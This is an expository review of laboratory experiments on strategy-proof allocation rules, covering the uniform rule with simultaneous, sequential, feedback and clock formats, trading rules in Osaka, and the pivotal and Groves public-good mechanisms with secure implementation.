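It may seem surprising that more pairs did not find the best equilibrium of the uniform rule, since its equilibria are clearly ordered. *Dominance of truthtelling and the lattice structure of Nash equilibria* (Bochet and Tumennasan, 2020) studies this ordering for strategy-proof and efficient rules that divide a fixed amount among people with single-peaked preferences. It adds one condition, *replacement monotonicity*. As Kurashita states it, the condition requires that when one person changes their report and receives at least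 as much as before, nobody else receives more. With two people this always holds, because anything one person gains is taken from the other.

Under these conditions the equilibrium outcomes form a *complete lattice* with the truthful outcome at the top. Any set of equilibrium outcomes then has a lowest equilibrium outcome that everyone likes at least as well as every outcome in the set, and a highest one that everyone likes no better than any outcome in the set. For a family of rules that includes the uniform rule, Bochet and Tumennasan prove the stronger result that the equilibrium outcomes are strictly ranked, so people never disagree about which of two is better.

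With peaks 16 and 4 the ranking has seven steps:

| Hours received | 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 12, 8 | 13, 7 | 14, 6 | 15, 5 | 16, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

Two students who report exactly the hours in any column are in equilibrium, and neither alone can move the pair to the next column. If they change their reports together, from 12 and 8 to 13 and 7, each gains a point.

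With peaks 16 and 4, 14 of the 15 pairs that reached an equilibrium reached the one that pays everyone most. With peaks 9 and 11, 19 of 21 did. This fits the idea that people prefer that equilibrium, although most of those pairs at 16 and 4, and more than half at 9 and 11, got there by both telling the truth. A preference among equilibria does not help a pair that is not in equilibrium. If one student reports 12 and the other 4, the first has to notice the mistake, but in this version of the game the report was final before the student saw what the partner had done.

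### Learning over twelve rounds

The last six rounds repeated the peaks of the first six, so comparing the two halves shows whether practice helped. Brown and colleagues estimate that true reports were 5.6 percentage points more common in the second half, with a standard error of 2.0. Best responses rose by 2.1 points and the target share by 5.0, with standard errors of 2.4 and 2.8, so both estimates are consistent with no change. If truth-telling did rise faster than best responding, some students were replacing harmless false reports with true ones, which would not have raised their earnings.

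These estimates pool the simultaneous game with three other versions, which gave some subjects more information or asked them for several decisions. They do not show how much the 52 students in the simultaneous game learned. Even if the whole improvement applied to them, most of their reports in the second half would still have been false.

The fixed order of the peaks could also have distorted the comparison between them, because students had more practice by the later ones. Peaks 3 and 4 always came first in each half, and 9 and 11 always came last. But the truthful-report rate was 24.0% at peaks 3 and 4 and 54.8% at 9 and 11, a difference several times larger than the estimated effect of six rounds. Peaks 5 and 17 came just before 9 and 11 and had the lowest rate of all.

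### Larger groups and hidden preferences

These results come from pairs of students at one university, in four sessions. Brown and colleagues expect the simultaneous game to do no better with more players, because coordination becomes harder. They also note, drawing on Bochet and Tumennasan, that an equilibrium in a larger group is efficient as long as the person with the most extreme peak reports truthfully. If the group is in equilibrium, a few careless reports by others might then do little harm.

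Showing students their partner's peak is the more serious departure from the problem the rule is meant to solve, because an instructor who must ask two assistants for their ideal hours usually cannot assume that they know each other's. Seeing the partner's peak also gave the students less reason to tell the truth.

A later experiment hid the other players' preferences, though it used trading rules instead of the uniform rule. In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) put students at the University of Osaka in groups of five. Each student owned one of five objects arranged on a line and had single-peaked preferences over them. In two of the four treatments, each with 50 students, everyone submitted one complete ranking per round for twenty rounds. One of these treatments used top trading cycles, and the other used the *crawler*, a strategy-proof rule under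 which neighbours on the line swap objects whenever each prefers the other's.

Students ranked the objects truthfully 66.1% of the time under top trading cycles and 49.4% of the time under the crawler, compared with 35.3% truthful reports in the uniform-rule game. The reporting format explains little of the difference. The software accepted only the 16 single-peaked rankings of the five objects, so a random ranking would be truthful about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a random report under the uniform rule. Hidden preferences may have encouraged truth-telling, as the theory suggests they should, but the games also differed in group size, objects and rules, and no treatment varied only the information.

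Kurashita proved that the crawler's equilibrium outcomes form a lattice much like that of the uniform rule, with the truthful outcome at the top and everyone keeping their own object at the bottom. Top trading cycles has no such guarantee. Yet Chernulich and colleagues found significantly more truthful rankings under top trading cycles than under the crawler. Their students also achieved 86.3% of the welfare that truthful reports would have produced under top trading cycles, and 81.0% under the crawler. The size of the gap is uncertain because each treatment had only two sessions, but placing the truthful outcome above every other equilibrium outcome is evidently not enough on its own to get more people to report truthfully.

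## The same rule with turns, live feedback or a clock

Under the uniform rule, reporting the true peak is always a best response, but people may find this hard to see. Suppose a person with peak 5 is choosing between reports of 4 and 5. Either one can earn anything from 15 to 20 points, depending on what the partner reports, so someone who knows only these ranges has no reason to prefer the truth. To see its advantage, they have to compare the two payoffs separately for each report the partner could make, which economists call *contingent reasoning*. The two payoffs differ only if the partner reports 16 or more.

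Many people fail at contingent thinking even when only one case matters. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) describes a voting experiment that Esponda and Vespa published in 2014. A hidden state is red or blue with equal probability. A subject sees a signal that is right two times in three, then votes for a colour alongside two computers that know the state. If the state is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability two thirds. The subject earns $20 if the majority votes for the true colour. The subject's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the state is blue. Voting blue is therefore a dominant strategy whatever the signal. Even after 40 rounds, 80% of subjects did not vote strategically.

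### What would make the truth easier to see

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a standard for rules that spare people this kind of reasoning. As Li explains in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), a strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at every point where a player could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if telling the truth is obviously dominant for everyone. The uniform rule with simultaneous reports fails this test because, for a person with peak 5, reporting 5 can earn as little as 15 points, while reporting 4 can earn as much as 20.

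Changing a rule's format can make it obviously strategy-proof. Suppose four people divide four goods, with priority set by a random order. Choosing in turn is obviously strategy-proof because each person can take their favourite of the remaining goods, and no other choice could get them anything better. Submitting ranked lists before learning the order is not, because an honest list might get someone their third favourite, while a list with their second favourite on top might get them their second favourite. Li reports that in a laboratory test of these two formats, 93% of games with turns ended in the dominant-strategy outcome, compared with 64% of games with lists.

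Some obviously dominant strategies are very hard to find because players have to plan many moves ahead. For example, in a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan therefore proposed stricter standards in 2023, based on how far ahead people must plan their own moves. Under the *one-step* standard, a player plans only the current move and their next one. The worst result of this short plan must be at least as good as the best result of any other current move. Under the *zero-step* standard, the current move must pass the same test on its own, even if the player makes every later decision badly.

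In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) argues that people can also recognise a dominant strategy by comparing neighbouring choices. Under the uniform rule, for a person with peak 5, reports of 6 and 7 lead to different hours only if the partner reports 14 or more, and then 6 gives an amount one hour closer to the peak. Someone who keeps moving to the better of two neighbouring reports will end up reporting their true peak. Zhang predicts that people will play dominant strategies more often in formats that show them such comparisons. With a clock, people repeatedly choose whether to stop or move one more step, so both theories predict that a clock should help.

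### Three more ways to run the uniform rule

Brown and colleagues compared three other formats with the simultaneous game. They used the same six pairs of peaks and again showed both peaks to both students.

In the *sequential* format, one student reports first, and the other sees that report before choosing their own. The uniform rule then divides the hours as before. This eliminates the bad equilibria if the second mover maximises their own payoff. With peaks of 17 and 5, for example, two reports of 10 are an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But if the student with peak 17 moves first and reports 17, the second mover can take any amount from 3 to 10 hours. The second mover takes 5 and the first gets 15, so a report of 10 is no longer optimal for the first mover. In theory, the drawback is that the first mover has no dominant strategy, because a second mover who ignored their own payoff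 could respond to a truthful report in a way that made it a bad choice.

The *feedback* format is the simultaneous game with extra information on the screen. Each student sees which report their partner's cursor is on and what each of their own possible reports would pay against it. Both can keep moving their cursors until time runs out, and only the final positions count.

The *clock* format, which Arribillaga, Massó and Neme devised, works in steps:

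1. Both students start with ten hours, and each requests 9, 10 or 11.
2. If one requests 9 and the other 11, the split moves by one hour. Any other combination ends the game with ten hours each.
3. The split keeps moving in the same direction, one hour at a time, until either student stops it or one of them has no hours left.

A truthful student requests a step towards their peak, lets the clock run while it brings them closer, and stops it at the peak. With peaks of 17 and 5, the split moves from 10 and 10 to the target outcome of 15 and 5, where the second student stops the clock.

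The clock is obviously strategy-proof and meets the one-step standard. A student who moves towards their peak and plans to stop at the next decision cannot end up further from it than they are now. Some moves also meet the zero-step standard. A student with peak 3 who requests 9 earns at least the 13 points that ten hours would earn, even if they then forget to stop the clock. The same request is riskier for a student with peak 9. Requesting 10 guarantees them 19 points, but if they request 9 and forget to stop the clock, they could end up with no hours and 11 points.

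### How the formats compared

| | Simultaneous | Sequential | Clock | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (sessions) | 52 (4) | 38 (3) | 46 (5) | 24 (2) |
| Target outcome | 48.7% | 53.9% | 43.8% | 73.6% |
| – when the target is ten hours each | 83% | 66% | 72% | 92% |
| – at the other peaks | 32% | 48% | 30% | 65% |
| Equilibrium share | 47.4% | 64.9% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| Both truthful | 14.1% | 18.4% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
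| Truthful reports | 35.3% | 34.6% first, 36.8% second | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Best responses | 71.3% | 60.5% first, 85.5% second | 62.0% | 87.5% |

Controlling for the peaks, Brown and colleagues estimate that feedback raised the share of target outcomes by 24.9 percentage points over the simultaneous game (standard error 5.0). The sequential format raised it by 5.2 points (standard error 2.8). The clock lowered it by 4.9 points (standard error 4.8), which is consistent with no effect.

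The equilibrium shares are comparable only between the simultaneous and feedback formats, because in the clock and sequential formats the equilibrium share and the best-response rate must use different definitions. Under a single definition, the equilibrium share could not exceed the best-response rate. For the clock with peaks 3 and 4, however, the published equilibrium share is 91.3% and the best-response rate is 66.3%. In the sequential format with peaks 16 and 4, the equilibrium share is 65.8%, although only 42.1% of first movers best responded.

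### Why second movers best respond without telling the truth

Second movers best responded 85.5% of the time but reported their true peak only 36.8% of the time, about as often as students in the simultaneous game. Once they could see their partner's report, other reports were usually just as good as the truth. For example, if a second mover has peak 4 and the first mover has reported 12, any report from 0 to 8 gives the second mover 8 hours, the fewest they can get, so all nine reports are equally good. The true peak was the only best response in just 13% of second movers' rounds.

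First movers took little advantage of their position. Their reports were 3.7 hours from the peak on average, compared with 2.8 in the simultaneous game, and only 60.5% were optimal against a partner who would best respond. This rate may be slightly too low, because Brown and colleagues list only the true peak as optimal for the first mover when the peaks are 16 and 4. A first mover with peak 16 would also get 16 hours by reporting anything from 17 to 20. The published outcomes imply that this affects at most five of the 228 first reports, so the correct rate is at most 62.7%.

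The sequential format produced a small gain overall, with a large gain at some peaks and a large loss at others. When the target was ten hours each, first movers reported on the wrong side of ten in 20 of 76 rounds. For example, if a first mover with peak 3 reports 12, a partner with peak 4 can take 8 hours, and the split is no longer equal. These errors could explain up to 20 of the 26 pairs that missed the target at those peaks. At the other peaks, the second movers' accurate responses more than made up for the first movers' mistakes.

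### Why changing reports favour the truth

Students in the feedback format best responded about as often as second movers, but told the truth in 50.3% of reports, probably because their partner's report kept changing. For the student with peak 4, any report from 0 to 8 is a best response while the partner's cursor is at 12. The range narrows to 0 to 5 if the cursor moves to 15, and only 4 is a best response if it reaches 17. A student who looks for one report that is a best response to every position the partner has shown will end up at the true peak, without having to imagine any of those positions.

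Brown and colleagues recorded the cursors ten times a second to check this. In 73% of rounds with feedback, the true peak was the only report that was optimal against every partner report the student had seen. They then fitted a model in which the probability of choosing report x is proportional to

exp(1.41 × E(x) + 1.79 × D(x))

Here E(x) is 1 if x was optimal against every partner report seen and 0 otherwise, and D(x) is 1 if x is the true peak and 0 otherwise. The model predicts a 35% chance of reporting the true peak when nine reports have been optimal, as they are against a fixed report of 12, and a 55% chance when only the true peak has been optimal. Overall, it predicts truthful-report rates of 36.5% for second movers and 50.6% with feedback. These are almost exactly the observed rates, but the model was fitted to the same data.

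The changing reports may be only part of the explanation. When Brown and colleagues fitted the model separately to each format, the weight on the true peak was 2.35 with feedback and 1.66 for second movers. They suggest that the peak is more attractive when the partner keeps moving, because a student who reports it never needs to adjust. The weight could also reflect a tendency to report the number shown on the screen, which the model cannot separate from an understanding of dominance.

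More truth-telling and more best responses both help pairs reach the target outcome, since a pair needs only one player to tell the truth and the other to best-respond. Students still reached it less often than the players in a simple simulation, who occasionally switched to a best response against their partner's current report and reached the target 96.8% of the time.

The feedback screen showed students their partner's tentative report and also calculated their payoffs, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A bigger limitation is that feedback was tested in only two sessions, with 24 students in total. Even if both had outperformed all four simultaneous sessions, this would happen by chance one time in 15, so a test that treats each session as one observation could not find a significant difference at the 5% level. The gain is large and appears at all six pairs of peaks,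 but it needs replication with more groups.

### Where the clock went wrong

The clock made truthful play somewhat more common, but the target outcome was no more common. In a review of experiments on simpler formats, Zhang also notes that better individual play does not always improve outcomes. The decisions that Brown and colleagues recorded show where students went wrong.

| Decision | Correct | Rate |
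|---|---|---|
| First request | 312 of 552 | 56.5% |
| Let the clock run towards the peak | 433 of 456 | 95.0% |
| Stop at the peak | 58 of 95 | 61.1% |
| Stop when the clock is moving away from the peak from the start | 35 of 125 | 28.0% |
| Stop after passing the peak | 3 of 12 | 25.0% |

Peaks of 16 and 4 require seven correct decisions from each student: the first request, five decisions to continue, and one to stop. At the average rates, both first requests would be correct 32% of the time (0.565²), and all ten decisions to continue would be correct 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At least one student would stop at the right point 85% of the time. Multiplying these gives 16%, close to the 19.6% of pairs that reached the target. In this calculation, errors in the first request lower the success rate more than errors in the ten decisions to continue, although Brown and colleagues emphasise how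 errors accumulate over long paths.

The first request also caused students to miss the target when it was ten hours each. Under the clock, seven of the nine possible combinations of requests lead to ten hours each, so students choosing at random would have reached this target 78% of the time. The actual rate was 72%. With peaks 3 and 4, students miss the target only if one of them requests 11 hours despite wanting far fewer than ten.

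Students' poor record on stopping is hard for the theories of simplicity to explain. A student who stops at their peak gets 20 points for certain, the highest payoff in the game, so the decision meets even the zero-step standard. Yet students chose correctly much less often when they should have stopped than when they should have continued. Comparing decisions by the same student, Brown and colleagues still found that students were 42 percentage points less likely to choose correctly when the right choice was to stop. Meeting the zero-step standard raised the rate of correct choices by only about four percentage points, and the evidence for that effect is weak.

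The design of the screen may explain much of the gap. The clock kept running unless a student pressed a button to stop it, so a student who did nothing would be right whenever the correct choice was to continue and wrong whenever it was to stop. The 95% success rate may therefore partly reflect inaction. Researchers could test this by requiring an active choice at every step.

The clock sessions are also hard to compare with the other formats because they took place in June 2021, almost four years after the others, and had eight or ten students each, while most of the earlier sessions had 14. Differences between the groups of students could have hidden a modest benefit from the clock or created part of its apparent disadvantage.

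### Feedback and menus in matching

Daniel Stephenson, one of Brown's co-authors, had already tested live feedback in school choice, where a rule assigns students to schools based on their ranked lists. In *Assignment feedback in school choice mechanisms* (Stephenson, 2022), subjects saw their tentative school while they were still ranking schools. The experiment covered top trading cycles, deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism. Under deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants provisionally and can replace them with higher-priority ones. Under the Boston mechanism, schools give final places to those who rank them first before considering anyone else, so a student who honestly ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find their second choice already full.

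Feedback increased equilibrium assignments under all three rules but did not increase truthful reporting. Live information therefore helps people reach equilibrium under rules other than the uniform rule, but whether it also increases truth-telling may depend on the rule or on what subjects see. Brown and colleagues note that school systems in Wake County, North Carolina, and Inner Mongolia have offered similar feedback, so it is also practical.

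Often no obviously strategy-proof format exists. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) notes that deferred acceptance has one only if the schools' priorities meet very restrictive conditions. In *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, Bó and Hakimov (2022) propose an alternative that works for more rules. Each person picks a favourite from a menu. If the rule later gives that object to someone else, the person picks again from a smaller menu, and at the end everyone keeps their last pick.

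Bó and Hakimov compared menus with ranked lists and with obviously strategy-proof formats. More subjects were truthful with menus than with lists under top trading cycles, but menus made no difference to truth-telling under serial dictatorship, where people choose in a fixed order of priority. Obviously strategy-proof formats produced the most truthful play wherever they were available, but they were no more efficient than menus, because the remaining mistakes were more likely to reduce payoffs.

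In the obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles, subjects made the truthful choice 93% of the time when it meant taking their favourite object at once, but only 56% of the time when it meant passing and waiting for something better. Bó and Hakimov attribute the gap to the foresight that passing requires. The Texas students showed the opposite pattern. They usually let the clock run when they should have, but often failed to stop at their ideal amount. A need for foresight cannot explain both results, though the reversal might occur because the clock continues by default.

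### Why a step-by-step format helped in Osaka

The Osaka experiment of Chernulich and colleagues most directly tests whether breaking a decision into steps is enough. Besides the two treatments with ranked lists, they ran top trading cycles and the crawler in stages, with 50 students in each treatment. Under staged top trading cycles, students first choose any of the five objects. If someone else receives it, they choose an available neighbour of that object. Under the staged crawler, students keep their own object or ask for a neighbouring one, and two students who ask for each other's objects swap. Students then decide at each stage whether to keep what they hold or continue in the same direction. Only the staged crawler is obviously strategy-proof.

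| Rule and format | Share of truthful welfare | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, lists | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Top trading cycles, stages | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Crawler, lists | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Crawler, stages | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% |

Stages raised welfare under the crawler and lowered it under top trading cycles, so running a rule in stages does not by itself raise welfare. Students in both staged formats learned when an object had gone to someone else, so that information cannot explain the difference. Chernulich and colleagues think the crawler benefits from its safe choices between stopping and continuing, but they acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate this cause. The crawler's advantage over top trading cycles with lists is also uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant once they allow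 for correlation within sessions.

The staged crawler's 94.2% rate of truthful first choices partly reflects an easier task. A student only has to pick the right direction, and random choice would succeed 40% of the time. In staged top trading cycles, the student has to name their favourite of five objects, and random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The crawler's lead is still 42 percentage points, about twice the 20-point gap expected from random choice.

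The staged crawler and the uniform-rule clock are both obviously strategy-proof, but a mistake has different consequences in each. A student who stops too early in the crawler leaves with the object they hold, and the others can go on trading. A student whose neighbour does not agree to a swap at one stage may still be able to trade later. In the clock game, one wrong first request or early stop fixes the hours of both students.

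## Public-good mechanisms with one equilibrium or many

Under the uniform rule, a false report often gives the same payoff as the truth, and these ties create extra equilibria. Some rules for choosing a *public good*, which everyone can use once it exists, produce even more ties, but under another, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium. Economists have compared two of these public-good rules to test whether extra equilibria keep people from playing their dominant strategy.

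### The pivotal mechanism

Two neighbours are deciding whether to build a playground. After paying a share of the cost, person 1 would gain 5 from it and person 2 would lose 4. The gain exceeds the loss, so building it is efficient. But if a planner added up the values people reported, person 1 could report 100 and person 2 could report −100.

The *pivotal mechanism*, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, makes people pay for changing the decision. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2003), in *Secure Implementation*, analyse it with these same two values. The rule has two parts:

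1. If the reported values add up to zero or more, the planner builds the playground. Otherwise the planner does not.
2. A person whose report reverses the decision that the other report alone would have produced pays the size of that other report. Nobody else pays anything.

If both tell the truth, the planner builds the project. Person 2's report alone would have stopped it, so person 1 pays 4 and is left with 1. Person 2 pays nothing but loses 4. The planner keeps the payment.

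If person 1's true value is v1 and person 2 reports r2, building the playground changes person 1's payoff by v1 + r2, once the payments are included. Person 1 therefore wants the playground when v1 + r2 is positive. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy because it makes the planner apply exactly this test.

Person 1's report affects their own payoff only through the decision, so every report that produces the decision they prefer is equally good for them. As a result, there can be many equilibria.

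| Reports | Playground? | Payments | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −4 (true) | yes | 4, 0 | 1, −4 | yes |
| 20, −1 | yes | 1, 0 | 4, −4 | yes |
| 2, −8 | no | 0, 2 | 0, −2 | yes |
| 5, −8 | no | 0, 5 | 0, −5 | no |

With reports of 2 and −8, person 1 could get the playground only by reporting 8 or more, and would then pay 8 for something worth 5. Person 2 could let it go ahead by reporting −2 or higher, but would then lose 4 instead of paying 2. Neither gains by changing their report, so the playground isn't built, even though building it would be efficient. The neighbours still lose less in total than under truthful reporting, 2 instead of 3, because the planner collects less from them.

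An equilibrium can even block a project that both people want. Suppose each neighbour would gain 5 from the playground but both report −6. To get it built, either of them would have to report at least 6 and pay 6, which is more than they would gain, so neither changes their report. In the example with values 5 and −4, Saijo and colleagues show that equilibria fill about half of the space of possible reports.

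### Early experiments, with and without payoff tables

In 2000 Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac explained the pivotal rule to groups of five or ten people, who each knew only their own value. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) write in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* that fewer than 10% of the reports were truthful. Attiyeh and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was not worth considering further for practical use.

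In 2001, Kawagoe and Mori tested whether subjects had trouble working out what their reports would pay. The share of truthful reports was 16% when subjects had only the rule and 47% when they also had a table of payoffs. Even with the table, which spared subjects the arithmetic, more than half of the reports were false, though some of these may have paid as much as truthful ones.

### A Groves mechanism for choosing a level

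The pivotal mechanism belongs to a family called *Groves mechanisms*. In all of them the planner chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, net of cost. Each person i then receives the transfer

t_i = (the others' reported value of the outcome) − (its cost) + (a term that i's report cannot affect)

A negative transfer is a payment. The transfer makes each person's payoff rise and fall with the total of their own true value and the others' reported values, which is the total the planner maximises if the person reports truthfully.

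Now suppose two people share a study room and must decide how many hours a day to keep it open. Each has a peak, p1 or p2, and loses the square of the distance between the chosen level y and that peak. Opening hours cost nothing. The level with the highest total reported value is the average of the two reported peaks:

y = (r1 + r2) / 2

If the extra term is zero, person 1's transfer is

t1 = −(y − r2)²

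so person 1 pays the squared distance between the chosen level and person 2's reported peak. Person 1's payoff is then

−(y − p1)² − (y − r2)² = −½(p1 − r2)² − ½(r1 − p1)²

Person 1 can't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero if person 1 reports their true peak and negative otherwise. Truthful reporting is therefore person 1's only best response to any report by person 2, and the same holds for person 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to report truthfully.

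The table shows this for a person with peak 12 whose partner reports 4.

| Own report | Hours open | Loss from the level | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 36 | 4 | −40 |
| 12 (true) | 8 | 16 | 16 | −32 |
| 14 | 9 | 9 | 25 | −34 |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 64 | −64 |

A report of 20 gets this person their ideal 12 hours, but they pay four times as much as they would if they reported truthfully. The mechanism is expensive even when everyone reports truthfully. With peaks of 12 and 17, the room opens for 14.5 hours, and each person loses 6.25 from the compromise and pays another 6.25.

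### Secure implementation

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, propose a standard that this mechanism meets and the pivotal mechanism does not. A mechanism *securely implements* a rule if, for every combination of preferences, some dominant-strategy equilibrium gives the rule's outcome and every Nash equilibrium does too. Saijo and colleagues prove that if any mechanism securely implements a rule, asking people directly for their preferences also does, so a designer need consider only direct-revelation mechanisms.

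They also prove that a rule is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the *rectangular property*. This property applies, for any true preferences, to every profile of reports in which each person would do equally well by telling the truth, holding the others' reports fixed. Any such profile must give the same outcome as if everyone had told the truth.

Under a strategy-proof rule, a lie is a best response exactly when it leaves the person as well off as the truth would. A profile of lies is an equilibrium exactly when this holds for every person. Under the rectangular property, all such profiles give the target outcome, as secure implementation requires.

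The property also splits into two simpler requirements: the rule must be non-bossy, and it must have what Saijo and colleagues call the *outcome-rectangular property*. This second requirement means that if no single person's switch to the truth would change the outcome, everyone switching together must not change it either. The uniform rule is non-bossy but fails the second requirement, because two people with peaks of 17 and 5 who both report 10 can change the split only by changing their reports together. The pivotal mechanism is bossy because, in the playground example, person 2 can report −3 instead of −4 and cut person 1's payment by a point without affecting person 2's own payoff.

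Any efficient, strategy-proof rule for a yes-or-no project has an equilibrium with the wrong decision, whatever payments it uses. Suppose again that both neighbours would gain 5 and both report −6. An efficient rule must reject the project because the reports add up to −12, and it must still reject it if one neighbour switches to the truth, because 5 − 6 is negative. Since the switch does not change the decision, strategy-proofness implies that it cannot change that neighbour's payment. Otherwise a person with one of those two values would gain by reporting the other. Neither neighbour therefore gains by switching to the truth, so both lying is an equilibrium, and the project is rejected although both want it. Saijo and colleagues prove this for any number of people.

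A yes-or-no decision stays the same over wide ranges of reports, so false reports can be best responses to one another. A level on a continuous scale can change with every change in a report, so all Groves mechanisms are secure in the study-room setting, as are some rules for dividing private goods with payments. Fewer rules are secure without payments. In single-peaked voting, a secure rule that selects exactly one outcome for each set of reports must let a single person choose among all the outcomes it can produce, so median voting is not secure.

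Saijo and colleagues find a secure rule for yes-or-no projects that gives everyone a veto. The rule qualifies as secure because they count rejection as acceptable whatever people want. Two people who both favour a project can still veto it in equilibrium, but under this standard that outcome is acceptable.

### The two mechanisms in the laboratory

*Secure Implementation Experiments*, by Timothy Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, compares the pivotal mechanism with the Groves mechanism for choosing the level of a public good. Saijo and Yamato (2007) give detailed counts in a Japanese article on the subject, *セキュア遂行*.

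Eighty subjects took part in four sessions of twenty. Each mechanism had one session at Tokyo Metropolitan University in June 1998 and one at Purdue University in February 2003. Each session had two types of subjects, ten of each, and every subject met a different partner of the other type in each round. The Tokyo sessions lasted eight rounds and the Purdue sessions ten, which gives 180 pairs of reports for each mechanism.

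The experimenters never explained either rule. Each subject chose a number from 1 to 25 using a table of their own payoffs for all 625 combinations of choices. In the pivotal sessions, the project was worth −6 to one type and 8 to the other, so the planner should build. In the Groves sessions, the peaks were 12 and 17. The numbers were relabelled reports, and the sheet didn't show which one was truthful. Unlike the Texas students, these subjects could not choose the truthful report out of honesty or because they saw their peak on a screen, so the experiment measures whether people find a dominant strategy in a table of payoffs.

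Under the pivotal mechanism, each type had two dominant strategies, the true report and a neighbouring report that always gave the same payoff. Each type had only one under the Groves mechanism, where discrete payoffs created a few ties, but the only equilibrium was still for both players to use their dominant strategies.

| | Pivotal | Groves |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria among 625 profiles | 327 | 1 |
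| Both play a dominant strategy | 90 pairs (50.0%) | 146 pairs (81.1%) |
| Another equilibrium | 61 pairs (33.9%) | none possible |
| No equilibrium | 29 pairs (16.1%) | 34 pairs (18.9%) |
| Equilibrium share | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| Chance share of equilibrium | 52.3% | 0.2% |

Pairs played dominant strategies significantly more often under the Groves mechanism in eight of the ten rounds, though in two of those the difference was significant only at the 10% level. These eight results are not independent, because they come from just two sessions per mechanism. Saijo and Yamato sometimes describe the 50% and 81% as shares of subjects' choices, but they counted pairs. The rates for individuals must be between 50% and 75% under the pivotal mechanism and between 81% and 91% under the Groves mechanism.

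Failures to play the dominant strategies were scattered under the Groves mechanism, where no combination of reports other than the equilibrium occurred more than three times. Under the pivotal mechanism, 61 of the 90 pairs that missed the dominant strategies were still in equilibrium. In 60 of those 61 pairs, the reports led the planner to build the project, as truthful reports would have. The planner did not build it in the remaining pair or in any of the 29 pairs that were out of equilibrium.

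Of the 327 pivotal equilibria, 165 block the project, so one case in 151 is remarkably few. The payoffs may explain this. A blocking equilibrium here requires a report of −8 or less from the person who dislikes the project and 6 or less from the person who wants it. If either plays a dominant strategy and the other best responds, the project goes ahead. Hagiwara (2019), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*, suggests that subjects reached equilibrium this way, since best responding to a partner's strategy should be easier than finding a dominant one.

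### What the comparison identifies

Subjects played dominant strategies much less often in the pivotal mechanism than in the Groves mechanism, but they made costly mistakes about equally often. In 16% of the pivotal pairs and 19% of the Groves pairs, at least one subject could have earned more by changing their report. The pivotal mechanism's lower rate of dominant play therefore comes from pairs in which the dominated reports did not reduce their senders' earnings. The similar rates of costly mistakes do not show that subjects understood the two games equally well, because the chance shares differ widely.

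It is also hard to attribute the results to the number of equilibria itself. If each person has a single best response that is the same whatever the other person reports, there can be only one equilibrium. A subject who searches the payoff table then finds the highest payoff in the same place each time, without thinking about equilibrium. In the pivotal table, each of the partner's choices leaves the subject with at most two different payoffs, each repeated across many of the subject's own choices, so the dominant strategy could be harder to spot even for someone who never considers what the partner will do.

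The loss from misreporting also differs between the games. In the pivotal game, a subject with value −6 whose partner plays a dominant strategy loses nothing by choosing 25, the far end of the scale. In the Groves game, a subject with peak 12 whose partner is truthful loses about 51 points by choosing 25. But the loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so a subject who misses by one step loses only about a third of a point before rounding. Yet subjects choose the exact number most of the time. The single highest number in the table can explain this precision, which is hard to explain by the size of the loss.

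A better test would hold the ties fixed and change only the bad equilibria. Saijo and colleagues describe a suitable rule, a Groves mechanism that divides a cake among several people. Someone who values cake too little to receive any can understate that value further without changing anything, so the lie ties with the truth. Under the right conditions, every equilibrium still gives the target outcome. If people played this rule as well as they played the Groves mechanism in the experiment, the pivotal mechanism's trouble would more likely come from its bad equilibria, and if they played it worse, from the ties.

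Nash equilibrium usually describes people who know each other's preferences, but Hagiwara points out that these subjects knew only their own. The count of 327 equilibria therefore applies to a game in which players have more information than these subjects had. The prediction for the Groves mechanism is more robust, because Saijo and colleagues prove that a strategy-proof rule with the rectangular property gives the target outcome in equilibrium whatever people believe about one another's preferences.

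### A later test with both players' payoffs

Homma and colleagues ran the pivotal mechanism again at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2013 and 2014, this time with tables that showed both players' payoffs. Forty subjects played twenty rounds in pairs, choosing numbers from 0 to 20. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one type of player and 13 to the other, and each player paid half the cost if it went ahead. Equilibria made up 233 of the 441 possible profiles, or 52.8%, nearly the same share as in the earlier experiment.

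Both players used a dominant strategy in 60.5% of the 400 pairs, and 92.5% of the pairs were in equilibrium. None of the equilibria blocked the project. Dominant play was more common than in the earlier pivotal sessions, but these subjects had more rounds, fewer choices and more information, and there was no new Groves treatment for comparison.

Subjects also often played a dominant strategy without reporting their true value. Only 72 of the 400 reports from the player with value 9 were 9, while 224 were 8, which is also a dominant strategy. Both players reported their true values in just 26 pairs (6.5%). Subjects had not heard the rule, so they had no reason to see 9 as more honest than 8.

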